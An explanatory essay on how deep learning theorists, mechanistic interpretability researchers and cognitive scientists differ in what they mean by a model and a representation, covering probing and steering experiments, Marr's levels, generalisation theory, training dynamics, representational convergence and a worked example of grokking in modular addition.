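# Why deep learning theorists and interpretability researchers disagree about what models are

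## Three research fields and what they mean by a model and a representation

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. An automatic procedure tunes the weights until the program does well on examples, and nobody writes down the rules that the finished program follows. Language models, the networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, have billions of weights. Researchers in several fields are trying to explain what the tuning has produced. Learning theorists look for mathematical laws that describe how networks train and how well they then handle new data. Mechanistic interpretability researchers study the internal components of a trained network to explain how it works. Cognitive scientists apply theories and experiments that psychologists and philosophers developed to study minds. All three groups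 talk about models and representations, but they often mean different things by these words. Some of their disagreements start with this difference in meaning, including the one about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims that their developers or users intend.

### Networks and training

Mathematically a network is a function, f(x; θ). The x is the input, for instance a piece of text, and θ (theta) stands for all the weights together. Once θ has a value, the network turns input into output through a long series of multiplications, additions and simple nonlinear steps. Training is the search for a good θ. It needs a loss, L(θ), which is a number that is high when the network does badly on the training data, and it needs a rule for bringing that number down. The usual rule is gradient descent. The computer works out in which direction a change of the weights would raise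 the loss fastest, and moves all of them a small step the opposite way:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

Here t counts the steps, ∇L is the gradient (the direction in which the loss increases fastest) and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The weights start random, and the computer repeats the step many times. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that the whole procedure is observable, so an experimenter can record every weight and every value of the loss. They argue that the obstacle to a theory is complexity, since the weights, the data and the update rule interact in ways that are hard to summarise.

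For a language model, the loss measures how badly the network predicts the next token, which is a word or part of one. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of a common scheme that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". The network turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two main parts. Attention moves information between positions in the text, and then a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately. The hidden units inside the MLP are called neurons. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the total to produce a single number, its activation. The weights are fixed once training is over, while the activations change with each text.

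Neither part of a layer replaces the vector it receives. Each adds its output to it, and so, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out, the vector at any depth is a running sum. After two layers it equals

initial vector + attention₁ + MLP₁ + attention₂ + MLP₂

if one leaves aside some rescaling along the way. Researchers call this sum the residual stream. It matters to anyone who wants to look inside, because a sum has terms, and one can ask what each term contributed. At the top of the stack the network converts the last vector into a probability for every possible next token. Developers then usually train the model further, on examples of instructions and on human ratings of its answers, which changes the same weights again.

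In most texts, the next verb after "She drove her car" will be in the past tense, and the next verb after "She drives her car" will be in the present. A network that keeps track of tense will therefore predict better and have a lower loss, so it would be surprising if nothing inside a good language model differed between the two sentences. That leaves open what people mean when they say the model "represents" the past tense.

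### Three usual answers

For a learning theorist, a trained network is mainly the result of a training process. Simon and colleagues want a theory of that process that experiments could refute and that predicts coarse quantities, such as the error on new data as the network or the dataset grows. They call it learning mechanics and hope it will be to deep learning what physics is to the natural sciences. A theorist interested in tense might ask how much text a network must be trained on before its verb forms are usually right, and whether a network twice the size would need less. A good answer would be a short formula that holds for many networks and does not refer to particular neurons or sentences. Simon and colleagues concede that such a theory cannot by itself settle questions of meaning.

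Interpretability researchers usually describe the trained network as a mechanism made of features and circuits. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a structure in activation space that correlates with a concept and causally affects behaviour related to it. Often it is a direction, a fixed pattern across many neurons, since single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things (the superposition hypothesis offers a reason). A circuit is a set of connected features or components that together perform a computation. For tense, researchers would look for the direction that separates "drove" sentences from "drives" sentences, then for the attention components that carry this information to the position where the next verb is predicted. This would explain one network, and probably only partially, because most methods for finding circuits account for the choice of a single token, and other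 pathways may do the same job.

A cognitive scientist is more likely to see a model as a system with abilities and internal representations that well-designed behavioural experiments can reveal. In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) write that computer scientists have built something they do not understand, which is a new problem for them but one that cognitive science has faced for its roughly seventy years. Psychologists infer what goes on in a mind from people's errors, similarity judgements and associations. The same methods can work on a model whose weights a company keeps secret. An experimenter studying tense might use invented verbs, or verbs like "put" that look the same in past and present, and compare the model's mistakes with those of children or adults.

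### What it takes to represent the past tense

Much of the machine-learning literature uses "representation" for any internal state. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding notes in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023) that the word is then just a synonym for "activation", and in that sense every network represents every sentence it processes. David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision, defined a representation more narrowly in *Vision* (1982), as a formal system for making certain information explicit. For example, thirty-seven is 37 in Arabic numerals and 100101 in binary. Arabic numerals make it easy to see whether a number is a power of ten but hard to see whether it is a power of two, and binary does the reverse. It is therefore not enough to ask whether a system contains some information, because the form of that information determines what the system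 can easily do with it.

Philosophers of cognitive science also require a representation to have a certain function. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) defines representations as parts of a system whose function is to carry information about something outside it and so to drive suitable behaviour. The paper adds that it helps to distinguish the vehicle, the internal state that carries the information, from the content, which is what the information says. If a language model represents tense, the vehicle may be a direction in the residual stream, while the content is that the sentence is about the past. Researchers use "feature" for both, which causes considerable confusion.

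Saying that a model represents the past tense could mean that the network contains information about the past tense, that it uses this information, or that some state stands for the past tense and could therefore misrepresent it. Harding calls these criteria information, use and misrepresentation, and proposes a test for each.

Presence is the easiest to show, by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the tense from a network's activations. Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) did this for two open language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, in *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*. Their best probes reached the maximum score on 281 test sentences. Probes already scored above 90% on the initial vectors, before any layer had mixed in context. At that stage a probe can do well just by detecting words like "drove" and "will".

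A probe can find information in a network that the network does not use. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained one set of networks only on sentence pairs whose main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Yet when they probed these networks with sentences in both tenses, the probes identified the tense correctly 78 to 83% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and did about as well as on networks trained on mixed tenses. Much of this accuracy came from the networks' initial word vectors, which had been trained on other text. In a version of the experiment that used the full mixed-tense data and random word vectors, accuracy dropped to between 60 and 63%. These were small networks of older designs, but the logical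 point does not depend on size. As *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) puts it, a probe sets an upper limit on the information a network could be using.

To show that a model uses information, researchers have to change an activation and see what happens to the output. Klerings and colleagues added a "past", "present" or "future" direction to the residual stream at one layer while the model wrote. When the model was generating text freely, the output was intact and in the intended tense in 94% of cases for Llama and 96% for Qwen. These figures are for the best layer and strength they found, and their own probe judged the tense. When the model had to copy or convert a given sentence, the best rate for tense was 73%. This is good evidence that the direction can control tense, but weaker evidence that the model relies on it without intervention, since a strong enough change might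 work through a mechanism that ordinary sentences never use. Erasing the information and checking whether performance drops comes closer to Harding's criterion. *Language Models as Models of Language* describes such experiments on an earlier model, BERT, in which researchers removed information about singular and plural and checked whether verbs still agreed with their subjects.

A readable direction also does not always give much control. *Representation Without Control* (2026) steered the model Gemma 3 4B along a direction separating realized financial outcomes from unrealized ones, a difference that should affect how much someone is willing to bet. The steering only weakly controlled the model's wagers.

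The remaining claim is that a state stands for something. Suppose the direction thought to represent tense actually responds to endings such as "-ed". It would pass many tests but fail on "Yesterday they put the boxes outside", where only "Yesterday" shows that the event is past. Suppose also that this sentence put the network into its "present" state and the model continued in the present tense. If the state stands for tense, it misrepresents the sentence, and that error explains the bad continuation. One can check this by moving the activation towards "past" and seeing whether the continuation improves. Harding thinks the possibility of such errors is part of what makes talk of representation explanatory. *Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects that criterion because representation and misrepresentation do not by themselves explain success or failure. Harding offers her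 criteria as building blocks for a theory, not as a strict definition, and philosophers still disagree about which networks, if any, meet them.

### Marr's levels

Marr also gave the best-known scheme for sorting such explanations, which he illustrated with a supermarket cash register. At the computational level, we ask what the register does and why. It adds, because addition fits what we expect of shopping: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference, paying for two piles separately comes to the same total, and returning an item cancels its price. Those conditions are enough to define addition. At the level of representation and algorithm, we ask how the register adds. It might use Arabic numerals, start with the rightmost digits and carry. At the level of implementation, we ask what its physical parts are. A child with a pencil may follow the same algorithm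 using entirely different physical parts. Marr thought the levels were only loosely connected, so researchers could often study a problem at one level without settling the others.

At the computational level, tracking tense helps a model predict text because verbs in a passage tend to share a tense. The algorithmic question is which states represent tense and what happens to them before the next verb. It is less obvious where the implementation level begins. Keller and Eisenmann place it at computer chips, which engineers understand very well. They also point out that the sequence of matrix multiplications is known exactly, though neither fact explains why a model behaves as it does. Ku and colleagues count the network's weights and units as its implementation.

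On that second reading, interpretability researchers start at the lowest level, implementation, where Ku and colleagues place the study of circuits. *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025) also identifies this as the level where the field does best. But interpretability researchers also aim to explain the algorithm, and they make a claim about it when they say that a direction represents tense and that later components use it. Cognitive scientists tend to start at the computational level, with the task the model was trained to do, and use behaviour to work down to the algorithm. The risk is that a model may solve the same problem as people by quite different means, which *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) describes as agreement at the computational level and divergence at the algorithmic one.

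Learning theorists do not fit any of Marr's three levels very well, because they study how a system comes to have its algorithm. In *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised* (2012), Tomaso Poggio, who had worked out the levels with Marr in the 1970s, added learning above computation and evolution above learning. He wrote that one could even argue that knowing the learning algorithm and its built-in assumptions is deeper and more useful than knowing the details of what a system has learned. Many learning theorists would still defend something like this, and it is a large part of their disagreement with interpretability researchers, who study those details. Poggio included objections from two colleagues. Keith Nishihara thought that learning has its own computational, algorithmic and physical levels, and so belongs beside Marr's levels rather than above them. Joel Leibo doubted that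 one could completely describe a complex system at a "learning" level, as one is supposed to be able to do at the others. Nishihara's version seems better for neural networks, where the loss, the update rule and the machines that run it can be studied separately. In the same note, Poggio dismissed deep learning networks as probably "just a distraction", so his case for learning theory did not rest on the systems that now dominate it.

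Poggio is hard to assign to one field because he has worked on both the mathematics of learning and the brain's visual system. Thomas Griffiths, the senior author of the paper by Ku and colleagues, holds posts in psychology and computer science at Princeton. Anders Søgaard, who wrote with Williams, holds posts in philosophy and computer science at Copenhagen. Some research programmes also fall between fields. Developmental interpretability, which Jesse Hoogland and others set out in 2023, grew out of the interpretability community but aims for a mathematical theory of the stages a network passes through as it trains.

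## Mathematical theory and measured laws of training

For decades the main question in learning theory was when a system that does well on its training examples will also do well on new ones. The usual answer was a generalisation bound, a theorem of roughly this shape:

error on new data ≤ error on training data + (complexity of the function class) / √m

Here m is the number of training examples, and the function class is the set of functions the system could have learned. If a method can choose among only ten rules and one of them fits a thousand examples, that rule probably reflects a real pattern rather than luck. If the method has so many rules that it could find one to fit any thousand examples, a good fit is no evidence of a real pattern.

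Theorists had several ways to measure complexity. The VC dimension is the largest number of examples that a class of functions can label in every possible way. Rademacher complexity is an average. Give each example xᵢ a label σᵢ of +1 or −1 by tossing a coin, find the function h in the class that agrees best with the tosses, and average that agreement over many rounds:

E_σ [ max over h of (1/n) Σ σᵢ h(xᵢ) ]

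The score is near 0 for a class that cannot fit coin tosses and 1 for a class that always can, in which case the bound is useless.

### The random-label experiment

Neural networks often have more weights than training examples, so by these measures they ought to generalise badly. In the mid-2010s many theorists hoped that trained networks were nevertheless simple in some way that counting weights misses. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They trained standard image classifiers on the true labels, then used the same networks and training settings on a copy of the data in which each image had a label drawn at random.

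On CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes, a network with about 1.65 million weights reached 100% training accuracy on random labels but 9.78% accuracy on new images, about what guessing gives. When trained on the true labels, the same network also reached 100% training accuracy and classified 85.75% of new images correctly. On ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger network fitted 95.20% of the random labels. Training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer.

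The network, the images and the training rule were the same in both runs. Any measure of complexity that depends only on those three things therefore has the same value for the network that generalises and the one that does not, and that value must be high because the function class can fit random labels. Counting only the functions that training can reach does not help. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that if this smaller class were simple, the networks could not have fitted random labels. The size of the function class therefore cannot explain why networks generalise, even when the class is restricted in advance.

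Regularisers, which developers add to discourage complicated solutions, cannot explain networks' accuracy on new data either. One example is weight decay, which keeps pulling the weights towards zero. With all regularisers switched off, the ImageNet network still classified 59.80% of new images correctly, compared with 77.84% with all of them on and 0.1% for guessing. Regularisers therefore help, but most of that accuracy comes from something else. With two of them on, the network could still fit 91.18% of the random labels.

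A remaining option was to let the measure depend on the weights that training actually found, for example on how far they had moved from their starting values. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, computed several such bounds for a network with five layers of 1,024 neurons, trained on different numbers of handwritten digits. The error on new digits fell as m^−0.43, where m is the number of training examples, so each doubling of the data cut the error by about a quarter. The bounds grew at least as fast as m^0.68, so each doubling raised them by about 60%. This is because the weights move further when there are more examples to fit, and the bounds increase with that distance. The bounds behaved better with larger batches (more examples per training step). Older bounds based on the number of layers and neurons do shrink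 as data grows, but they are far too large. For this network and a million examples, such a bound is about 5, ignoring constants, while an error rate cannot exceed 1.

Nagarajan and Kolter then proved that a better choice of measure cannot always fix these bounds. Nearly all of them rely on uniform convergence, which requires the training error and the true error to be close for every function in the class at once. In three constructed examples, one of them a linear classifier, the class is narrowed as far as possible, to functions that gradient descent would produce from some training set and that have a true error below some small ε. Even then, uniform convergence guarantees nothing better than an error of 1 − ε. This is because, for a typical training set, the class contains a function that is nearly always right on new data but nearly always wrong on that set. Such a function is simple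 on a large scale but has tiny irregularities that make it misclassify the set. The proof does not cover training with explicit regularisation, and three constructed examples do not establish that all real networks behave this way. Still, the result is a good reason to study what training typically does instead of bounding the worst case.

### A network whose training one can solve

When many settings of the weights fit the training data equally well, performance on new data depends on which of them gradient descent reaches. Theorists call the tendency to reach some solutions rather than others an inductive bias. Zhang and colleagues described a simple case, a linear model with more weights than examples. If its weights start at zero, gradient descent ends at the exact fit with the smallest norm, meaning the smallest sum of squared weights. On handwritten digits, a method of this kind fitted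 every training label and made only 1.2% errors on new digits. But a small norm doesn't fully explain this accuracy, because preprocessing the images halved the error while raising the norm from about 220 to 390.

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks*, went further and solved the whole course of training for networks that have several layers but no nonlinear steps. The smallest version has two layers with one weight each. It multiplies the input x by a and then by b, so its output is ux, where u = ab. Let the data contain one pattern of strength s, meaning that the correct output is sx. With the loss ½(s − ab)² and very small steps, gradient descent gives

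da/dt = b(s − ab)  and  db/dt = a(s − ab)

The speed of each weight depends on the size of the other. By the product rule, du/dt = (a² + b²)(s − u). If the two weights start out equal they stay equal, a² + b² is then 2u, and

du/dt = 2u(s − u)

Growth is slow while u is near 0, because two tiny weights hardly move each other, and slow again near s, because little error is left. From a starting value u₀, the network has learned half the pattern at

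t = (1/2s) ln((s − u₀)/u₀)

If u₀ = 0.001, then t = 1.04 for a pattern of strength 4 and t = 3.45 for a pattern of strength 1. At time 1.04, the weak pattern is still at less than 1% of its final value. The strong pattern stays below 10% until about t = 0.76 and passes 90% by about t = 1.31. The loss of a network learning both patterns would plateau, drop suddenly, plateau for longer and then drop again.

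In a network with only one layer, by contrast, the single weight w obeys dw/dt = s − w. Starting near zero, it reaches half its final value at t = 0.69, whatever the pattern's strength s. The two networks can compute the same functions, so the order in which the deeper one learns patterns comes entirely from its dynamics, and a theorist who studied only the function class would never find it.

Real data contain many patterns at once. For a linear network, singular value decomposition splits the correlations between inputs and outputs into independent patterns, each with its own strength. From suitable starting weights, each pattern follows its own copy of the equation. Saxe and colleagues found that the formula closely matched simulations of linear networks that began from small random weights, and also a network with a nonlinear step. They warned that the agreement for nonlinear networks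 probably depends on the task.

In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018), Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli used this mathematics to study how children acquire concepts. Their example has four items: a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. The canary and the salmon can both move, and each item also has one property of its own, such as the rose's petals. The difference between animals and plants accounts for more of the data than the difference between canary and salmon or between oak and rose, so the network learns it first, and learns it abruptly. Children also tend to learn broad categories before narrow ones.

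In this work, "representation" means the list of hidden-layer activations for a given item. The mathematics determines these lists only up to a rotation, because rotating all the hidden vectors together and adjusting the next layer's weights to compensate leaves the output unchanged. The theory therefore predicts how similar the vectors for different items are, but not the activation of any single hidden neuron. After the first jump, the canary's vector is close to the salmon's and far from the oak's in every network trained this way. These networks meet Harding's criteria of information and use almost by construction, since the output depends on the item only through the hidden layer, but nothing in the theory requires a hidden state that could misrepresent something. The freedom to rotate is specific to linear layers. A nonlinear step applied to each neuron separately removes it, which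 is one reason to hope that single neurons in ordinary networks might mean something.

### Lazy and rich training

Linear networks can compute only linear functions. Theorists can also simplify in the opposite way, by letting the network stay nonlinear in its input and treating it as linear in its weights:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

Here θ₀ stands for the starting weights, and ∇f for how strongly the output responds to a small change in each weight. The approximation is good as long as the weights stay close to where they began. With a squared-error loss, and again with very small steps, the output for any input x then changes as

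df(x)/dt = Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ) (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))

where yᵢ is the correct answer for training example xᵢ and K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀). This K is the neural tangent kernel. It measures how much a correction to the output for x′ also shifts the output for x. K depends only on the starting weights, so it never changes, and training reduces to an old and well-understood method called kernel regression. For this method theorists can calculate the expected error on new data quite accurately.

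The drawback of a fixed kernel is that its measure of similarity between inputs does not change during training, so the network finds an answer without developing new features. Theorists call this lazy training, and they call it rich training when the features change. Kernel calculations tend to overestimate how much data an ordinary network needs, which suggests that rich training matters in practice.

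The scale of a network's output can determine whether its training is rich or lazy. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment by Lénaïc Chizat and others in which a "teacher" network with three hidden neurons supplies the correct answers and a "student" with 200 hidden neurons learns to match it. When the student's output was multiplied by 0.1, its weights grew and gathered along the teacher's directions. When it was multiplied by 30, the weights hardly moved, yet the loss still fell. A researcher who examined the weights would find the teacher's structure in the rich student, but more or less the initial random weights in the lazy one. Whether a network contains a readable mechanism can therefore depend on a training setting that has nothing to do with the task.

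In large networks, whether training is lazy depends on how the output is scaled with width. Suppose the output is a sum of contributions from N neurons. At the start the contributions have random signs, so their sum is of order √N, and dividing by √N keeps the output at a normal size. Training pushes all N contributions in a useful direction at once, so each needs to change by only about 1/√N to have a normal effect on the output. That change is 1% with 10,000 neurons and shrinks to zero in the limit of infinite width, so training is lazy. If the sum is divided by N instead, the output starts near zero and each neuron has to change by an amount that does not shrink with width.

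Greg Yang and Edward Hu extended this argument to networks of any depth. They wrote settings such as the learning rate as a constant times a power of the width, and asked which powers keep training from exploding or stalling. Every choice that does so leads to one of two limits, one in which the features are frozen and one in which they evolve. The scaling that gives evolving features is the maximal update parameterisation, or µP, which is probably the most useful practical result of recent theory. Under the standard scaling, the best learning rate falls as a network gets wider, so developers have to search for it again at each size. Under µP it stays nearly constant, so they can tune a small model and use the same settings for a large one. Simon and colleagues admit that the theory, which strictly holds only in the limit of infinite width, does not fully explain why this works so well at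 realistic widths. µP also ensures only that features change, and does not specify what they become.

Ordinary training of a language model is presumably rich. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning, the later and shorter training that adapts a finished model, is close to lazy. If so, fine-tuning mostly recombines features the model already had.

### Laws found by measurement

Nobody can solve the training equations for a large language model, but some measurements of these models follow simple formulas, the best known of which are the scaling laws. Within one family of architectures, the loss on new text falls as a power of the number of weights, the amount of data or the amount of computation, so each doubling of one of these multiplies the loss by the same factor. Developers use these laws to decide how to divide a budget between a bigger model and more data. Theorists have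 proposed several explanations, including the dimensionality of the data and the way networks pack many features into few neurons, but none can reliably predict the exponent for a realistic dataset before anyone has measured it.

A less famous law concerns sharpness, which is the curvature of the loss at the current weights in the direction where it curves most. Jeremy Cohen and others found in 2021 that when they trained with gradient descent on the full dataset, sharpness rose at first and then stayed near 2/η, where η is the learning rate. A simple case shows part of the reason. If the loss in some direction is (c/2)z², one step takes z to (1 − ηc)z. With η = 0.01, the threshold 2/η is 200. A curvature of 190 multiplies z by −0.9 at each step, so the oscillation dies out, while a curvature of 210 multiplies it by −1.1, so the oscillation grows. On a real loss surface, growing oscillations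 push the weights towards flatter regions, which lowers the sharpness. Theorists can now calculate this correction well enough to predict the path of the weights in realistic networks. They still do not know why sharpness rises initially, and the full account does not yet extend to the noisier training methods that developers use.

The neural feature ansatz (an ansatz is an educated guess at the form of an answer) comes closer to what a network has learned. Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan and colleagues reported in 2024 that after training

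W₁ᵀW₁ ∝ average over inputs of ∇ₓf ∇ₓfᵀ

where W₁ is the matrix of first-layer weights and ∇ₓf is the sensitivity of the output to each part of the input. The left side describes which directions in the input the first layer amplifies. The right side describes which directions affect the output. The match is inexact but often very good for the most important directions. It is a law about consistency, though. Both sides come from the trained network, so one cannot use the formula alone to work out from the data which directions the network will pick.

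Classifiers show another regularity, called neural collapse. Late in training, the last hidden vectors of all images in a class cluster tightly around their average, and the class averages end up at equal distances from each other. The arrangement is the same whether the classes are dog breeds or kinds of vehicle, so it doesn't help explain how the network tells a beagle from a basset.

### Whether different networks learn the same representation

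Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argued that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. If this held in a strong form, it would matter a great deal to all three fields. They define a representation as a function that assigns a vector to each input, and they compare two networks by checking whether both treat the same inputs as similar. Like the learning theorist's notion of a representation, this comparison ignores individual neurons and uses only the pattern of similarities.

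Huh and colleagues mainly measure the overlap of nearest neighbours. For each item in a test set, they list the ten or so items closest to it in each of two networks' representations, then count how many appear on both lists. Among 78 vision models, those that solved more tasks agreed more with each other. When the researchers gave vision models pictures from Wikipedia and language models the captions, the two kinds of model also agreed, and the agreement was greater for language models that predicted text better. They suggest that fewer representations can serve many tasks than a few, so broader training leaves less room for differences. They acknowledge as a limit that a caption and a picture do not contain the same information.

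The size of this effect depends on how it is measured. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger networks can look more alike for statistical reasons alone. In a space with many more dimensions than there are test items, even random vectors are nearly at right angles to each other, so two unrelated networks have almost the same table of similarities. Deeper networks also have more pairs of layers to compare, and researchers usually report the best-matching pair. To correct for both problems, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that pictures and captions no longer matched, recomputed the score many times, and counted only similarity above what shuffled data would usually produce.

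Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 captioned images. One common measure, centred kernel alignment, compares the complete tables of similarities. Its correlation with the language model's capability was 0.86 before the correction and 0.45 afterwards. For the nearest-neighbour measure, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Chance affects that measure much less to begin with, since it produces an overlap of only about 1% with ten neighbours and 1,024 items. They concluded that networks converge on local neighbourhoods and not on an overall geometry.

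*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this conclusion mixed up two differences between the measures, whether they are local or global and whether they take account of distances. The nearest-neighbour measure is local, but it also ignores distances and records only which items are neighbours. The paper therefore introduces a global measure that ignores distances too. It connects all the items in each network by the shortest possible set of links, a minimum spanning tree, and counts the links that two networks share. After the same correction for chance, this global agreement also grew with capability. When the shared links had to match in length as well, agreement weakened both locally and globally, and its growth with capability flattened as the requirement became stricter. So more capable networks increasingly agree about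 which items are related across the whole dataset, but agree much less about how closely those items are related.

Even if two networks had identical tables of similarities, this would not settle what the networks represent. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, apply a problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose an internal state occurs whenever there is a dog, and also when there is a horse in poor light. The state could represent dogs and sometimes be wrong, or it could correctly represent "dog or badly lit horse", and a table of similarities cannot determine which. Landau and Keren think the evidence supports only the weaker claim that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures. They argue that finding out what a state represents requires examining what later parts of the system do with it, and they recommend mechanistic interpretability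 for this.

### Singular learning theory

In the network with two weights, only the product of the weights matters. The settings a = 1, b = 2 and a = 2, b = 1 compute the same function, as does every other point on the curve ab = 2. Larger networks have many kinds of redundancy. The statistician Sumio Watanabe calls models like this singular, and he developed a theory in which their complexity is measured by the geometry of the redundancy instead of the number of weights.

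If a and b are picked at random between −1 and 1, their product falls within 0.01 of zero about 5.6% of the time, but within 0.01 of 0.5 only 0.7% of the time. The function that ignores its input therefore takes up about eight times as much of the space of possible weights as the function that halves its input. In general, the theory measures how quickly the volume of good weight settings shrinks as the loss is required to be closer to its minimum. If the loss may exceed the minimum by at most ε, the volume shrinks roughly as ε^λ, where λ is the learning coefficient. For an ordinary statistical model with k weights, all determined by the data, λ is k/2. For a singular model it can be much lower, and for the network with two weights it is 1/2 instead of 1.

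The coefficient matters because of what it does to a Bayesian learner, which considers all weight settings and gives more credit to those that explain the data better. With n examples, such a learner favours regions of weight space where

n × loss + λ ln n

is low. A region with a higher λ has to make up for it with a better fit. As n grows, fit counts for more, and the favoured region can change abruptly from a simple solution to a more complex and more accurate one. Researchers in developmental interpretability look for transitions of this kind during training.

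This suggests an answer to the puzzle of the random labels. A network that memorises them presumably has to set nearly all its weights precisely, while one that has found a real pattern can leave many of them free, so the second is far less complex than its number of weights implies. But gradient descent follows a single path, whereas a Bayesian learner surveys the whole space. The theory helps explain how a huge network can generalise, but it does not prove that gradient descent will find the solutions that do. How closely the two kinds of learning agree is an open problem. Simon and colleagues think singular learning theorists share their goal but use different tools.

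### The case for a mechanics of learning

Simon and colleagues argued in April 2026 that such results are the beginnings of a science. They gave five lines of evidence, each with a counterpart in physics.

| Line of evidence | Examples | Counterpart in physics |
|---|---|---|
| Settings that one can solve exactly | Deep linear networks, linearised networks | Harmonic oscillator, hydrogen atom |
| Limits that simplify | Infinite width, lazy and rich training | Gas laws for very many particles |
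| Simple empirical laws | Scaling laws, sharpness near 2/η, neural feature ansatz | Kepler's laws, Ohm's law |
| Theories of the training settings | µP, trading learning rate against batch size | Reynolds number in fluid flow |
| Behaviour common to many systems | Similar representations in different networks | Critical phenomena |

These lines of work are not equally strong. The exact solutions are undisputed, but they describe networks that nobody would use. Theorists have solved some networks that are nonlinear in both their weights and their inputs, such as small ones trained on modular addition, but only case by case. Work on infinite limits assumes that real networks roughly approximate infinite ones, which Simon and colleagues call the Discretization Hypothesis and list as unproven. The theories of training settings have the best practical record. One of them predicts that training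 will follow nearly the same path if a developer doubles both the learning rate and the batch size and halves the number of steps, and often it does. The dispute over similarity measures weakens one kind of evidence for common behaviour but not others. For instance, image generators with quite different architectures produce nearly identical pictures when they start from the same random noise, and anyone can check this by looking at the pictures.

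These results are strong evidence that training is lawful, but nearly all of them describe averages and other coarse quantities, as Simon and colleagues intend. A scaling law predicts the average loss over a large body of text, and two models with the same average can fail on different sentences. For deep linear networks, the theory does predict which distinctions the network will learn and in what order, but only because someone has written down all the patterns in the data and their strengths, which nobody can do for English. Simon and colleagues similarly note that people resort to deep learning for pictures because it is so hard to write down a mathematical function that tells cats from dogs. They also list a formal definition of "feature" among the theory's unsolved problems.

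On this evidence, a model is one sample from a training process. When two networks are trained on the same data from different random starting weights, theorists treat the differences between them as noise. This is a sensible way to discover laws, but it is of little use to someone who wants to know whether a particular network tracks tense or only reacts to words that end in "-ed".

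## A small network that several fields have explained: modular addition

Different kinds of explanation are easiest to compare when they are about the same network. The best example so far is a small network that adds two whole numbers and keeps the remainder after division by a fixed number p. Clocks do this with p = 12, so three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. There are only p² possible pairs of inputs, so a researcher can write down every right answer.

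### Grokking

In 2022 Alethea Power and others reported that networks trained on tasks of this kind can reach perfect accuracy on their training examples and then, much later, suddenly become accurate on new ones. They called this grokking. Nanda, Chan and colleagues studied it for p = 113 in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), using a single-layer transformer (the type of network behind language models) trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. Each number enters the network as a separate symbol, so nothing in the input shows that 4 comes after 3.

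Accuracy on the training sums quickly reached 100%, while accuracy on the other sums stayed low for about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data) and then rose to nearly 100%. A researcher who stopped at epoch 5,000 would have concluded that the network could only memorise. Without weight decay or similar regularisation, these networks never grokked. Grokking also required a small training set; with enough examples, accuracy on the training sums and the other sums rose at the same time.

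### Adding with waves

Nanda and colleagues took the trained network apart and found that it turns numbers into waves. It first replaces each number a with cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/p. These are the coordinates of a point on a circle, and the whole number k, the frequency, is how many times one goes round in counting from 0 to p. The attention and MLP layers then add the two angles, using a formula from school trigonometry and a similar one for the sine:

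cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

Finally, the network gives every possible answer c the score

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is a whole number of turns, and here that happens only for the correct remainder.

Take p = 7, a = 3 and b = 6. The sum is 9, so the answer is 2. With k = 1 the score does peak at c = 2, but 1 and 3 are not far behind. Other frequencies rank the wrong answers differently, so it helps to add several together:

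| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| k = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| k = 3 | 0.62 | −0.90 | 1 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Sum | −0.5 | −0.5 | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

With p = 113, a single frequency always gives two wrong answers a score of 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed uses the five frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If it weighted them equally, the right answer would score 5 and an answer off by one would score about −2.

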